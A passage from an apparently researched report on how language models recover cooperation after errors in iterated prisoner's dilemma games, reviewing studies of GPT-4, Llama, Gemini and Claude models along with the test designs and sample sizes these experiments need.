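These numbers are minimums, because an error counts only if it turns an intended cooperation into a defection while both players are still cooperating. Another random error occurs within the next five rounds 40 per cent of the time, and it can break a recovery or cause one. A tester who wants five rounds with no further error needs about 340 games with the ten-round design.

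A random ending also reduces the number of usable cases per game. If each round has a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, only 51 per cent of errors are followed by five more rounds, so 81 usable cases take 158 games even with an error scheduled in each. The protocol described earlier avoids this loss by guaranteeing at least 20 rounds. Its 100 games per condition give a margin of error of 9 percentage points around a share of 30 per cent.

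Comparing two models takes more games than describing one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between recovery shares of 30 and 50 per cent, a study needs about 90 games per model. For shares of 30 and 40 per cent, it needs about 350. The relapse rate is even harder to estimate because only pairs that have recovered can relapse. If 30 per cent of 81 pairs recover, the estimate is based on 24 pairs and has a margin of error of up to 20 points.

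Labelling rare behaviour, like measuring slip rates, takes many observations. To confirm that a model falls below Affonso's 3 per cent limit, a tester needs to observe 99 moves that each follow a defection, none of them cooperative.

### Many short games or a few long ones

A long game exposes one pair of agents to many errors, but those errors are not independent tests of recovery. If the pair stops cooperating for good after the first error, later errors affect players who already intend to defect, so a thousand more rounds still provide only one case of failed recovery.

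When a pair recovers repeatedly, its responses usually resemble each other. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases per pair and r is the correlation between them. Twenty pairs with five errors each provide 100 cases, but with a correlation of 0.5 these are equivalent to only about 33 independent cases. The two players in a game aren't independent either, so the tester should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole games instead of rounds or players.

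If a model always answers the same prompt the same way, separate games are not independent cases, so the tester should vary the wording, the labels and the round in which the error occurs from game to game.

Short games cut off slow recoveries. When two players each forgive one defection in ten, 23 per cent of games have still not returned to mutual cooperation 14 rounds after an error. People also take time to settle into a way of playing. In *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments* (2022), Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues had 92 people play 100 rounds with a fixed partner and concluded that experiments of fewer than 25 rounds mostly capture learning.

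A language model may not need those 25 rounds, but it still has to find out what its partner is like. Fontana and colleagues ran 100 games of 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They measured a model's settled behaviour by its average over the last ten rounds. Montero-Porras and colleagues analysed rounds 1–25, 26–50, 51–75 and 76–100 separately. A tester can likewise estimate the four memory-one probabilities for each block. If they change from one block to the next, a short test describes only the early phase.

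Longer games also lengthen the history in the prompt. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that showing models more of the history weakens their intention to cooperate, although some, such as Llama 3.3 70B, cooperate consistently. An error in round 80 may therefore have a different effect from one in round 6, even if the model's view of its partner is the same. To separate the effect of a longer history from that of the model's view of its partner, a tester can show only the last 20 rounds in every prompt, or schedule the same error early in some games and late in others.

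Telling agents when the game will end can distort the results of either design. Yao and colleagues found that their agents gave less weight to the other side's payoff as the game neared its end, and in Huynh and colleagues' ten-round games, cooperation collapsed in the final rounds. Placing the error early separates it from a planned defection at the end, but an error in round 3 leaves the players only two rounds to establish cooperation beforehand.

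For most tests, about 100 games of at least 20 rounds with one scheduled error are a better use of requests than a few very long games. A smaller set of 100-round games with random errors, perhaps with 20 pairs, can show whether pairs relapse, whether agents that forgive slowly eventually return to cooperation, and whether the long-run share of mutual cooperation matches the prediction from the four probabilities. With 20 pairs, the margin of error for a share can reach 22 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large discrepancy but too wide to rank similar models.

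## What language models do after a partner defects

In a 2023 study, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that defected once and then always cooperated. In later studies, some models returned to cooperation after most defections and others almost never did. These studies used different partners, game lengths and prompts, which can each change how a model responds to a defection.

### GPT-4 and the partner that defected once

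Akata and colleagues tested five models in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, which appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They told the models in the prompt that the game would last ten rounds, and they gave the two actions neutral names. The temperature was zero, and each model answered with a single token, so it could not reason in writing first. The payoffs were 10, 8, 5 and 0 instead of the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0.

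One scripted partner defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine rounds. The table shows how often each model defected against this partner and two simpler ones.

| Model | Partner always cooperates | Partner defects in round 1 only | Partner always defects | Model's points against the round-1 defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| Claude 2 | 90% | 80% | 80% | 88 |
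| text-davinci-003 | 90% | 10% | 40% | 74 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 72 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 72 |

Only GPT-4 went from full cooperation to constant defection because its partner defected once. Claude 2 defected most of the time whatever its partner did, and two models never defected. The older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 returned to cooperation. Its score of 74 points is possible only if it cooperated in round 1, defected once later and cooperated in the other eight rounds. But it also defected in nine rounds out of ten against a partner that never defected, so its return to cooperation is weak evidence of a forgiving strategy.

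To check whether GPT-4's behaviour depended on the prompt, Akata and colleagues changed the order and names of the options and described the payoffs as points, dollars or coins. They also tried two cover stories, explicit goals and longer games. GPT-4 and its partner both cooperated in at most a tenth of the rounds for every combination of labels and units except two that used coins. The researchers concluded that GPT-4's reluctance to forgive did not come from any particular feature of the prompt.

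One further change did make a difference. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player could make mistakes, it started to cooperate again.

Forgiveness was unlikely in this test partly because the partner defected in round 1, before it had ever cooperated. In the Harvard experiment with human players, a defection was much more likely to be an accident if the partner had already cooperated once. GPT-4 might have been more forgiving if the partner had first defected in round 6.

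Second, the script never retaliated, so GPT-4 gained by refusing to forgive. It earned 90 points, compared with 72 if it had cooperated throughout. If the partner had instead been a tit-for-tat player that defected by mistake in round 1, GPT-4's moves would have led to mutual defection from round 3 and earned it only 50 points, while steady cooperation would still have earned 72.

### Did GPT-4 calculate?

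Akata and colleagues acknowledge that constant defection is the equilibrium of a game with a known last round. A player who had worked this out would also have defected in round 1, or at least in round 10, but GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated, which gave up 2 points in the last round alone. The researchers also found that GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round or when they varied the probability that the game would continue. They suggest that it may have been unable to reason backwards from the end.

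In another version, the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in every round, which is the highest-scoring response. They interpreted this as maximising points, which would suggest that GPT-4 could calculate a best response when the prompt supplied the partner's plan. However, the word "defect" in the description of the partner might have been enough to trigger defection.

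GPT-4's change in behaviour after the notice about mistakes is harder to explain as calculation, because the notice did not change the best response. The game still had a known end, and cooperating after round 1 still earned fewer points against this script.

### A "fair" GPT-4

Guo (2023), in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, had copies of a later version of GPT-4 play each other for five rounds at temperature 1. Two cooperators received $200 each, two defectors received $100 each, and a lone defector received $300 while its partner received nothing. The prompt told each copy to pretend to be a human who cared about maximising payoffs and thinking strategically, and added either "fairness concern" or "selfishness". Each of the three pairings of these two prompts played 100 games.

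The table shows how often each type cooperated after each outcome of the previous round, with its own move written first.

| | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair GPT-4 | 99.4% | 2.3% | 75.0% | 5.7% |
| Selfish GPT-4 | 62.9% | 5.2% | 10.4% | 8.9% |

The fair copy of the model was no more likely than the selfish copy to cooperate after its partner had exploited it, but it was far more likely to cooperate after it had exploited its partner. Guo compares its play to tit-for-tat, which always cooperates after its partner cooperates and always defects after its partner defects.

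The 2.3 per cent figure is weak evidence of how the model treats accidents. When two fair copies played each other, both cooperated in 98.8 per cent of rounds, so nearly all the exploitation happened when a fair copy met a selfish one. The selfish copy seldom cooperated after exploiting its partner, so the fair copy was usually right to retaliate.

The four probabilities suggest that two fair copies would have trouble recovering from an accidental defection. If one defects by mistake and both then follow the table, they have about a 6 per cent chance of returning to mutual cooperation within five rounds. This estimate is rough, because the 75 per cent figure has a standard error of 7 percentage points and the copies behaved differently in different rounds.

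The copies of GPT-4 also wrote down reasons for their choices. Guo found that more than 95 per cent of cooperative choices in the first four rounds involved building a reputation, while fewer than 20 per cent involved concern for the other player. Some copies cooperated in the last round because they seemed to think that defecting could make the other player defect in the same round, which is impossible when both choose at once.

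### A hundred rounds with random partners

Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 play much longer games, of 100 rounds each, and instructed them in each prompt to score as many points as possible in the long run. The partner cooperated with a probability that was fixed within each game and varied between games from 0 to 100 per cent. The models saw only the ten most recent rounds and running totals.

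A partner that cooperates 95 per cent of the time looks like an unconditional cooperator with a 5 per cent error rate. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 rarely retaliated against partners that defected less than about 30 per cent of the time, and their moves resembled unconditional cooperation. Against partners that defected more often, their moves resembled grim trigger.

Llama 3 was much harsher. It cooperated less than 30 per cent of the time with every partner that ever defected, and nearly 100 per cent of the time with the partner that never did. Fontana and colleagues describe its play as exploitative and closest to grim trigger.

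Exploitation cannot fully explain Llama 3's behaviour. Defecting in every round earns the most against a random partner, whatever its probability of cooperating, because that partner doesn't react to anything. But a player trying to maximise points would also have exploited the partner that always cooperated, and Llama 3 did not. Its behaviour looks more like a harsh response to any defection it sees than a plan to maximise points.

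Llama 3 could not follow a strict grim trigger strategy in this set-up, because its prompt included only the last ten rounds. Against a partner that cooperated 90 per cent of the time, about 35 per cent of ten-round windows contain no defection by the partner. The prompt could still include Llama 3's own recent defections, which may have kept it defecting after the partner's original defection had dropped out.

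The number of past rounds shown to the model also mattered in a separate test with a partner that always defected. When Llama 2 saw only the last ten rounds, it learned to defect and kept doing so. When it saw the whole game, it also began to defect within five to ten rounds, but then gradually reversed and was cooperating fully after round 50. A tester who saw only the later rounds might have mistaken this for extreme forgiveness. Fontana and colleagues suggest a bias towards positive words and difficulty in using long prompts as explanations. The number of rounds shown did not change how Llama 3 or GPT-3.5 played.

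In *The Memory Curse* (2026), by contrast, the models tested became less willing to cooperate when they saw more of the history. The two results are compatible because the studies used different models and partners. Both mean that a measured forgiveness rate applies only to the amount of history the model could see.

### The same model in different company

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) did not announce a last round. Each game had a fixed 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, and no game exceeded 30 rounds. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the prompt, they gave the models the chance of ending, told them to maximise their total score and asked for a short explanation before each move.

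In most of the tournaments, two copies each of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash began alongside ten fixed rules such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Rules and models that scored well had more copies in the next phase. One tournament reintroduced a random player in every phase. Another added Claude 3 Haiku and kept only two of the fixed rules, a random player and a program that guesses its partner's strategy.

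The recovery figures in the table are the chance that two cooperating copies of the model, after one defects by accident, both cooperate again within five rounds. They are calculated from the published probabilities.

| Tournament | GPT-4o mini: cooperates after being exploited | GPT-4o mini: recovers | Gemini 2.5 Flash: cooperates after being exploited | Gemini 2.5 Flash: recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
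| Fixed rules, 10% chance of ending | 15.5% | 13% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Fixed rules, 25% chance of ending | 18.5% | 31% | 1.7% | 5% |
| Fixed rules and a returning random player, 10% | 23.4% | 27% | 11.0% | 5% |
| Mostly language models, 10% | 47.3% | 40% | 9.1% | 9% |

GPT-4o mini's rate of cooperation after being exploited tripled between the first tournament and the last, as did its calculated chance of recovery, although the rules and the chance of a game ending were the same. A tester who took the probabilities from only one of these tournaments would judge the model very differently depending on which one they chose.

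Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret these changes as adaptation. They argue that both models became more forgiving when a random player kept returning, and that Gemini cooperated more in the last tournament because it recognised partners that could reciprocate. But each rate is an average over all the partners that exploited the model, and the mix of partners changed between tournaments. A model that always forgives one kind of partner and never forgives another will have a different average in each tournament even if its behaviour stays the same.

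The last tournament began with four random players among twenty, and the other participants rarely defected first. Many of the defections that GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku forgave may therefore have come from the random players, and forgiving a random player only loses points. The researchers ran each tournament once, so nobody knows how much the rates would vary between runs.

Claude 3 Haiku, which played only in that tournament, was the most forgiving of the three models. Two copies would have an 88 per cent chance of recovering within five rounds. Its generosity did it little harm, since it grew from four copies to five while GPT-4o mini fell from four to three. Gemini, the least forgiving, grew to six.

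The tournament with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round shows which models adjusted to how long a game was likely to last. When a game will probably end after the current round, retaliation cannot make defection unprofitable, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated only 2 per cent of the time. GPT-4o mini cooperated 96 per cent of the time, more than it did when the chance of ending was 10 per cent, and died out. But adjusting to the expected length of the game does not explain why Gemini almost never forgave in the first tournament, where games could last long enough for cooperation to be worthwhile.

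### Twenty-five models and a moving target

Affonso's April 2026 study, discussed in earlier sections, compared 25 models in games announced as ten rounds long. The models played each other, themselves and fixed rules. Their average cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

Cooperation rates differed mostly by developer, but those differences did not last. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models cooperated about 40 per cent of the time and its larger models about 70 per cent.

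In both studies, GPT-4o mini cooperated more than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but one generation later Google's model was the more cooperative. This reversal contradicts any general claim that Google's models are ruthless and OpenAI's are trusting, which is how Payne and Alloui-Cros describe them. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, so a small model's result does not predict a large one's, even within one generation.

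The same models also cooperated at different rates in the two studies. With a 10 per cent chance of ending, GPT-4o mini cooperated 88 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 85 per cent. In Affonso's games, the figures were 50 and 28.5 per cent. The partners, the horizon and the prompt all differed, so comparing the two studies cannot show which of these caused the difference.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in almost every first round and in 57 per cent of last rounds. The decline could come from retaliation against partners that defected, planned defection near the end, or both. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7 per cent of the time in every round, so testing whether it restores cooperation after an error would first require a different prompt that gets it to cooperate.

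Affonso also shows three models' replies to the same history, in which both players cooperated for four rounds and then the partner defected twice while the model kept cooperating. In round 7, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated because it would benefit both players in the long run. GPT-5 Nano defected, citing the partner's repeated defections. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated to maintain its reputation, which seems inconsistent with Affonso's label for the Gemini 3 models, "grudge-holders". Single replies illustrate how models explain their choices, but they are not a sound basis for estimating how often a model forgives.

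### Four explanations for retaliation

One explanation is that some models have a disposition to retaliate. If so, they should still retaliate when the partner, the horizon and the wording change. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the best candidate, because in every tournament it cooperated after at most 11 per cent of the rounds in which it was exploited. GPT-4 is a weaker candidate. It still did not forgive when the labels and story changed, but it did when the prompt included a sentence about mistakes.

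Another explanation is **correct play in a finite game**. If this is the reason, a model should respond to the length of the game. GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini did not adjust sensibly, while Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly stopped cooperating when games were likely to end immediately. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in an announced last round. A late defection by the Gemini models may well be calculated, but this would not explain a refusal to forgive in round 3 of a long game.

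The models could also be imitating textbook strategies. So much has been written about the prisoner's dilemma that any large model's training data probably includes descriptions of tit-for-tat and grim trigger. In about three quarters of the explanations that Payne and Alloui-Cros sampled, GPT-4o mini and Gemini commented on what kind of player they were facing, and some explanations named a strategy. The researchers doubt that memorised answers explain the results, because models with identical prompts played differently and there is no published guidance on playing against other language models.

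Their argument counts against the models copying one winning strategy, but it does not rule out imitation, since two models could have learned different habits from the same literature. The prompt also made the game easy to recognise because it used the standard payoffs and asked for the letter C or D. Akata and colleagues used neutral letters and unfamiliar stories, and GPT-4 still behaved like grim trigger. This suggests it did not need the familiar labels, though it may still have recognised the payoffs.

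A tester can check whether a model is imitating play it has read about by using unusual payoffs and a story that doesn't resemble the prisoner's dilemma, then asking the model privately what game it is playing. If a model retaliates only when it recognises the game, its score is weak evidence of how it would respond to a partner's failure in ordinary work, such as a late delivery.

**Sensitivity to the prompt** has the most direct support. In Guo's study, replacing "fairness concern" with "selfishness" in both players' prompts cut cooperation from 99 to 9 per cent. Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. When 195 people played against GPT-4 with and without this step, both sides cooperated slightly more often when GPT-4 made a prediction first, but the people's scores did not change.

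These explanations are sometimes compatible. A model may tend to retaliate unless a sentence in the prompt prevents it, and that sentence may work because the model learned in training that noisy games call for forgiveness. A tester can establish how much the behaviour changes when one condition is varied and the rest stay fixed. If adding one sentence makes a model that never forgave always forgive, its score with either prompt reflects the prompt as much as the model.

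### What carries over to newer models

Some models newer than GPT-4 still retaliate immediately. Four of the five models that Pal and colleagues questioned, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, always defected after a partner had exploited them. But exploited copies of GPT-5.5 hardly ever retaliated in the trials in which Ufeoshi and colleagues let models offer compensation, though copies of Mistral Large 3 nearly always did.

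Whether models retaliate permanently is much less certain. GPT-4 defected for nine rounds against a partner that had returned to cooperation. Affonso's forgiveness rate covers only the next round, so it cannot show whether Gemini 3 Flash would do the same.

In 2023, GPT-4 returned to cooperation when its prompt mentioned mistakes. This is the result from that year that matters most for noisy games, but later comparisons do not settle whether newer models respond the same way. The prompts that Payne and Alloui-Cros describe contain the payoffs, the chance of ending and the history, but no warning about errors. The same is true of the sample prompt that Affonso prints. The GPT-4 result is therefore a reason to include the warning in a test, but it is not evidence that the warning will work on a model released three years later.

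A direct retest would repeat the original script with a current model, with and without the sentence about mistakes. It should then, one change at a time, move the defection from round 1 to round 6, replace the announced ending with a continuation probability, and replace the script with a tit-for-tat partner that defects once by mistake. These changes would show whether the model defects because its partner defected at the start, because the ending is announced, or because the partner never retaliates.

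## How strategies written by language models fare under errors

In the studies of GPT-4 and its successors, the model chose one move at a time. A model can instead write a complete strategy in words, which a program can then play for any number of rounds. In January 2025, Willis and colleagues tested two models this way in 1,000-round matches, with and without random errors. With errors, cooperative strategies from ChatGPT-4o did better against each other than two tit-for-tat players would, while those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than the tit-for-tat pair under two of the three prompt styles.

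### From a written strategy to a program

Willis and colleagues asked each model for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, using three styles of prompt. In "Default", they explained the game and asked for a strategy. In "Refine", they also had the model criticise its strategy and rewrite it. In "Prose", they described a real-world situation with the same incentives, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, and only later asked the model to adapt its plan to the game.

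Each model wrote 25 strategies for every combination of attitude and prompt style. ChatGPT-4o then turned all the strategies, including Claude's, into Python programs. The researchers fixed a faulty program by hand if the intended strategy was clear, and otherwise replaced the strategy.

For each model and prompt style, the 75 programs played each other in 20 tournaments with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the noisy matches, each move had a 10 per cent chance of being flipped. Axelrod, the software library that ran the matches, flips a move after the player has chosen it, so these are implementation errors that both programs can see.

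Willis and colleagues had models write strategies as programs because models that pick single moves can miss simple patterns, such as an opponent that copies them. Users can also inspect a program before deploying it. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, a later study of group games, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add that querying a model once per strategy costs far less than querying it every round.

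### What cooperative pairs earned

Even two players who always mean to cooperate lose points to errors. With 10 per cent flips, both moves come out as cooperation in 81 per cent of rounds, exactly one does in 18 per cent, and neither does in 1 per cent. A pair's average payoff per player is therefore

0.81 × 3 + 0.18 × 2.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.89 points a round.

The 2.5 is the average of 5 and 0. Two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 at any error rate. The other values below come from the same calculations as those for 5 per cent errors.

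| Two players who both use | Points a round, 10% flips |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.89 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.81 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | 2.74 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.60 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 |
| Always defect | 1.29 |

These long-run averages suit a 1,000-round match because the opening rounds hardly affect the total. The next table shows what pairs of cooperative strategies written by the same model earned.

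| Prompt | ChatGPT-4o, no errors | ChatGPT-4o, 10% flips | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no errors | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 3.00 | 2.62 | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Refine | 2.99 | 2.61 | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Prose | 2.82 | 2.74 | 2.64 | 2.51 |

With the Default prompt, Claude and ChatGPT-4o look the same without errors. With errors, Claude's pairs lost 0.92 points a round and ChatGPT-4o's lost 0.38. The flips themselves account for only about 0.11 of Claude's loss, and the rest came from how the programs responded.

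Claude's score of 2.07 is an average over many pairings, so some of them must have done worse than two tit-for-tat players. Willis and colleagues conclude that about half of all rounds ended in mutual defection, but this estimate is somewhat too high. Random flips alone guarantee some rounds in which only one player defects, and once these are counted, an average of 2.07 implies mutual defection in 31 to 42 per cent of rounds.

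Willis and colleagues noticed that Claude's strategies, unlike ChatGPT-4o's, often compare their own running total with the opponent's, which may explain part of the loss. When an error makes only one of two cooperating players defect, a gap of 5 points opens between their scores. A player that retaliates once it is 20 points behind would, by chance alone, fall that far behind in about three out of four 1,000-round matches against a partner that always means to cooperate. The study did not test whether these comparisons caused the breakdowns.

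The attitude in the prompt also predicted robustness poorly. With the Default prompt, pairs of Claude's neutral strategies earned 2.31 under errors, more than pairs of its cooperative strategies. The Prose prompt helped most, and Willis and colleagues suggest this is because Claude understood accidental defections better when it reasoned about a real-world scenario.

These results for noisy interactions appear only in the preprint. The short conference version, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* (Willis, Du and Leibo, 2025), covers only ChatGPT-4o and only interactions without errors.

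### How one attitude takes over a population

Willis and colleagues also asked which attitude would spread if users copied whatever earned the most. They used a Moran process, which the Axelrod library's documentation (*Moran Process*) describes as a simulation of natural selection. Their population had 12 players, each with one attitude.

1. Every player plays a match against each of the other 11. For each match, it draws one of the 25 strategies for its attitude at random.
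2. The software adds up each player's points.
3. It picks one player to copy, with a probability proportional to that player's points.
4. It picks one player to remove, with equal probability for all, and puts the copy in its place.
5. It repeats these steps until all 12 players have the same attitude.

An attitude that dies out cannot return, so every run ends with one attitude taking over the population. If all attitudes earned the same, each would take over in a share of runs equal to its starting share of the population. In a balanced population, with four players of each attitude, that share is 33 per cent.

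The published payoffs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the Default prompt show how errors change the first step of a balanced run. The points below are per-round totals across a player's 11 opponents.

| Attitude | Points, no errors | Chance that the copied player has this attitude | Points, 10% flips | Chance that the copied player has this attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 16.1 | 23% | 16.7 | 29% |
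| Cooperative | 26.5 | 38% | 20.6 | 35% |
| Neutral | 26.7 | 39% | 21.1 | 36% |

The aggressive players earned almost the same with errors as without, but they became more likely to spread because the others lost so much when playing each other. Over 100 runs from a balanced start, errors raised the rate of aggressive takeovers from 4 to 15 per cent, and from 16 to 37 per cent with the Refine prompt.

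For ChatGPT-4o, the increases were from 14 to 16 per cent with the Default prompt, from 19 to 28 with Refine and from 13 to 23 with Prose. With only 100 runs per condition, chance could explain any one of these three increases, but is unlikely to explain either of Claude's.

Another explanation, from Willis and colleagues, is that errors can hide aggression because a victim can't be sure a defection was deliberate. This fits the Prose results, where aggressive players from both models earned more with errors than without, but not the Default and Refine results, where their earnings stayed level or fell.

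The takeover rate is therefore an indirect measure of recovery. It depends on how well cooperative players recover from errors with each other, but also on how good the model's aggressive strategies are, so a model can have a low rate simply because it writes poor ones.

### Newer models

In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) ran the same test on four Chinese models, with 500 runs per condition. GPT-5.4 Mini turned all the strategies into programs, so differences in the models' coding ability could not affect the comparison. The table shows aggressive takeovers from a balanced start with the Default prompt.

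| Model | No errors | 10% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 44% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 28% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 42% |

Qwen3-Max had the fewest aggressive takeovers without errors and the most with them, although its result with errors is too close to DeepSeek's to rank the two. Aggressive takeovers were more common with errors in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, and in seven their rate with errors exceeded the 33 per cent expected if attitude made no difference.

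*Not a Monolith* follows an extension that the same author ran in May 2026 on four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also with 500 runs per condition. Errors again increased aggressive takeovers in every combination of model and prompt. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the Default prompt, they rose from 2 to 24 per cent. The extension measured sensitivity to errors as the percentage-point fall in cooperative takeovers.

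| Model | Default | Refine | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | −1 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 3 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 14 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 7 | 28 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2025 study) | 12 | 17 | 9 |
| ChatGPT-4o (2025 study) | 11 | 10 | −3 |

The reported average fall was about 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this gap is weak evidence of progress. The older figures come from 100 runs per condition, so each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points, and the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 7. Including the smaller uncertainty in the new figures raises the standard error of the comparison between the models to about 7.8 points. About 40 per cent of the time, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the reported 7 points.

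More runs would not remove all the uncertainty, because they reuse the same 25 strategies per attitude. A fresh set from the same model might behave differently. The coding also differed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's own developer's model turned its strategies into programs, whereas ChatGPT-4o did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (*Not a Monolith* states that the original study used each provider's own model, but Willis and colleagues describe using ChatGPT-4o throughout.)

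The comparison between models also depends on the measure. With the Default prompt, cooperative takeovers by Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by only 9 points, but aggressive ones rose by 22 because neutral takeovers also fell. Neutral strategies cooperate almost as much as cooperative ones, so replacing them with aggressive ones also reduces cooperation. Aggressive takeovers by the older Claude rose by 11 points with the same prompt, which makes it the less sensitive model by this measure. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the newer model writes more robust strategies.

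Zúñiga Bolívar also used separate sets of strategies for games with and without errors, and the models knew about the errors when they wrote the set for noisy games. The difference between the two conditions therefore combines the effect of the errors with the effect of the warning. Testing the strategies written for error-free games in noisy ones would separate the two effects. Neither extension reports what cooperative pairs earned under errors, so the newer models cannot be compared with the 2.89 yardstick.

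### What this says about agents that choose each round

These tests apply directly to an agent that will run a program written by a model. A tester can also examine such a program far more thoroughly than a model's behaviour. Willis and colleagues (2026) checked each program's response to all 5,461 possible histories of its opponents' moves in a seven-round game with four players. A seven-round game with two players and errors has the same number of histories, because each round has four possible outcomes. The tester could list every history in which a program stops cooperating and see whether one flipped move is enough to make it stop.

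A written strategy shows what a language model considers a good plan, but not whether the model would follow that plan if it chose its move in each round. A program does not misread a long history, change its behaviour when the prompt is reworded or defect because of an unlucky random draw, but it also cannot reconsider its plan. Willis and colleagues point out that a fixed program fails to adapt when play reaches a situation that its rules don't cover, and a run of errors can create such a situation. A model choosing each move might recognise that a conflict began by accident, or it might keep retaliating after its written strategy would have stopped.

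Payne and Alloui-Cros had models reason about their particular opponent before each move, whereas a model writing a strategy has to prepare for opponents it has never met. The assigned attitudes are another difference, since an agent in use may not be told to be aggressive or cooperative.

To measure the gap between a model's written strategy and its own play, a tester can have the model write a strategy and turn it into a program. The program and the model then each play the same scripted partners with the same saved errors. During the model's games, the tester also runs the program on each history the model faces and records whether the two choose the same move. The tester should count moves after a partner's defection separately.
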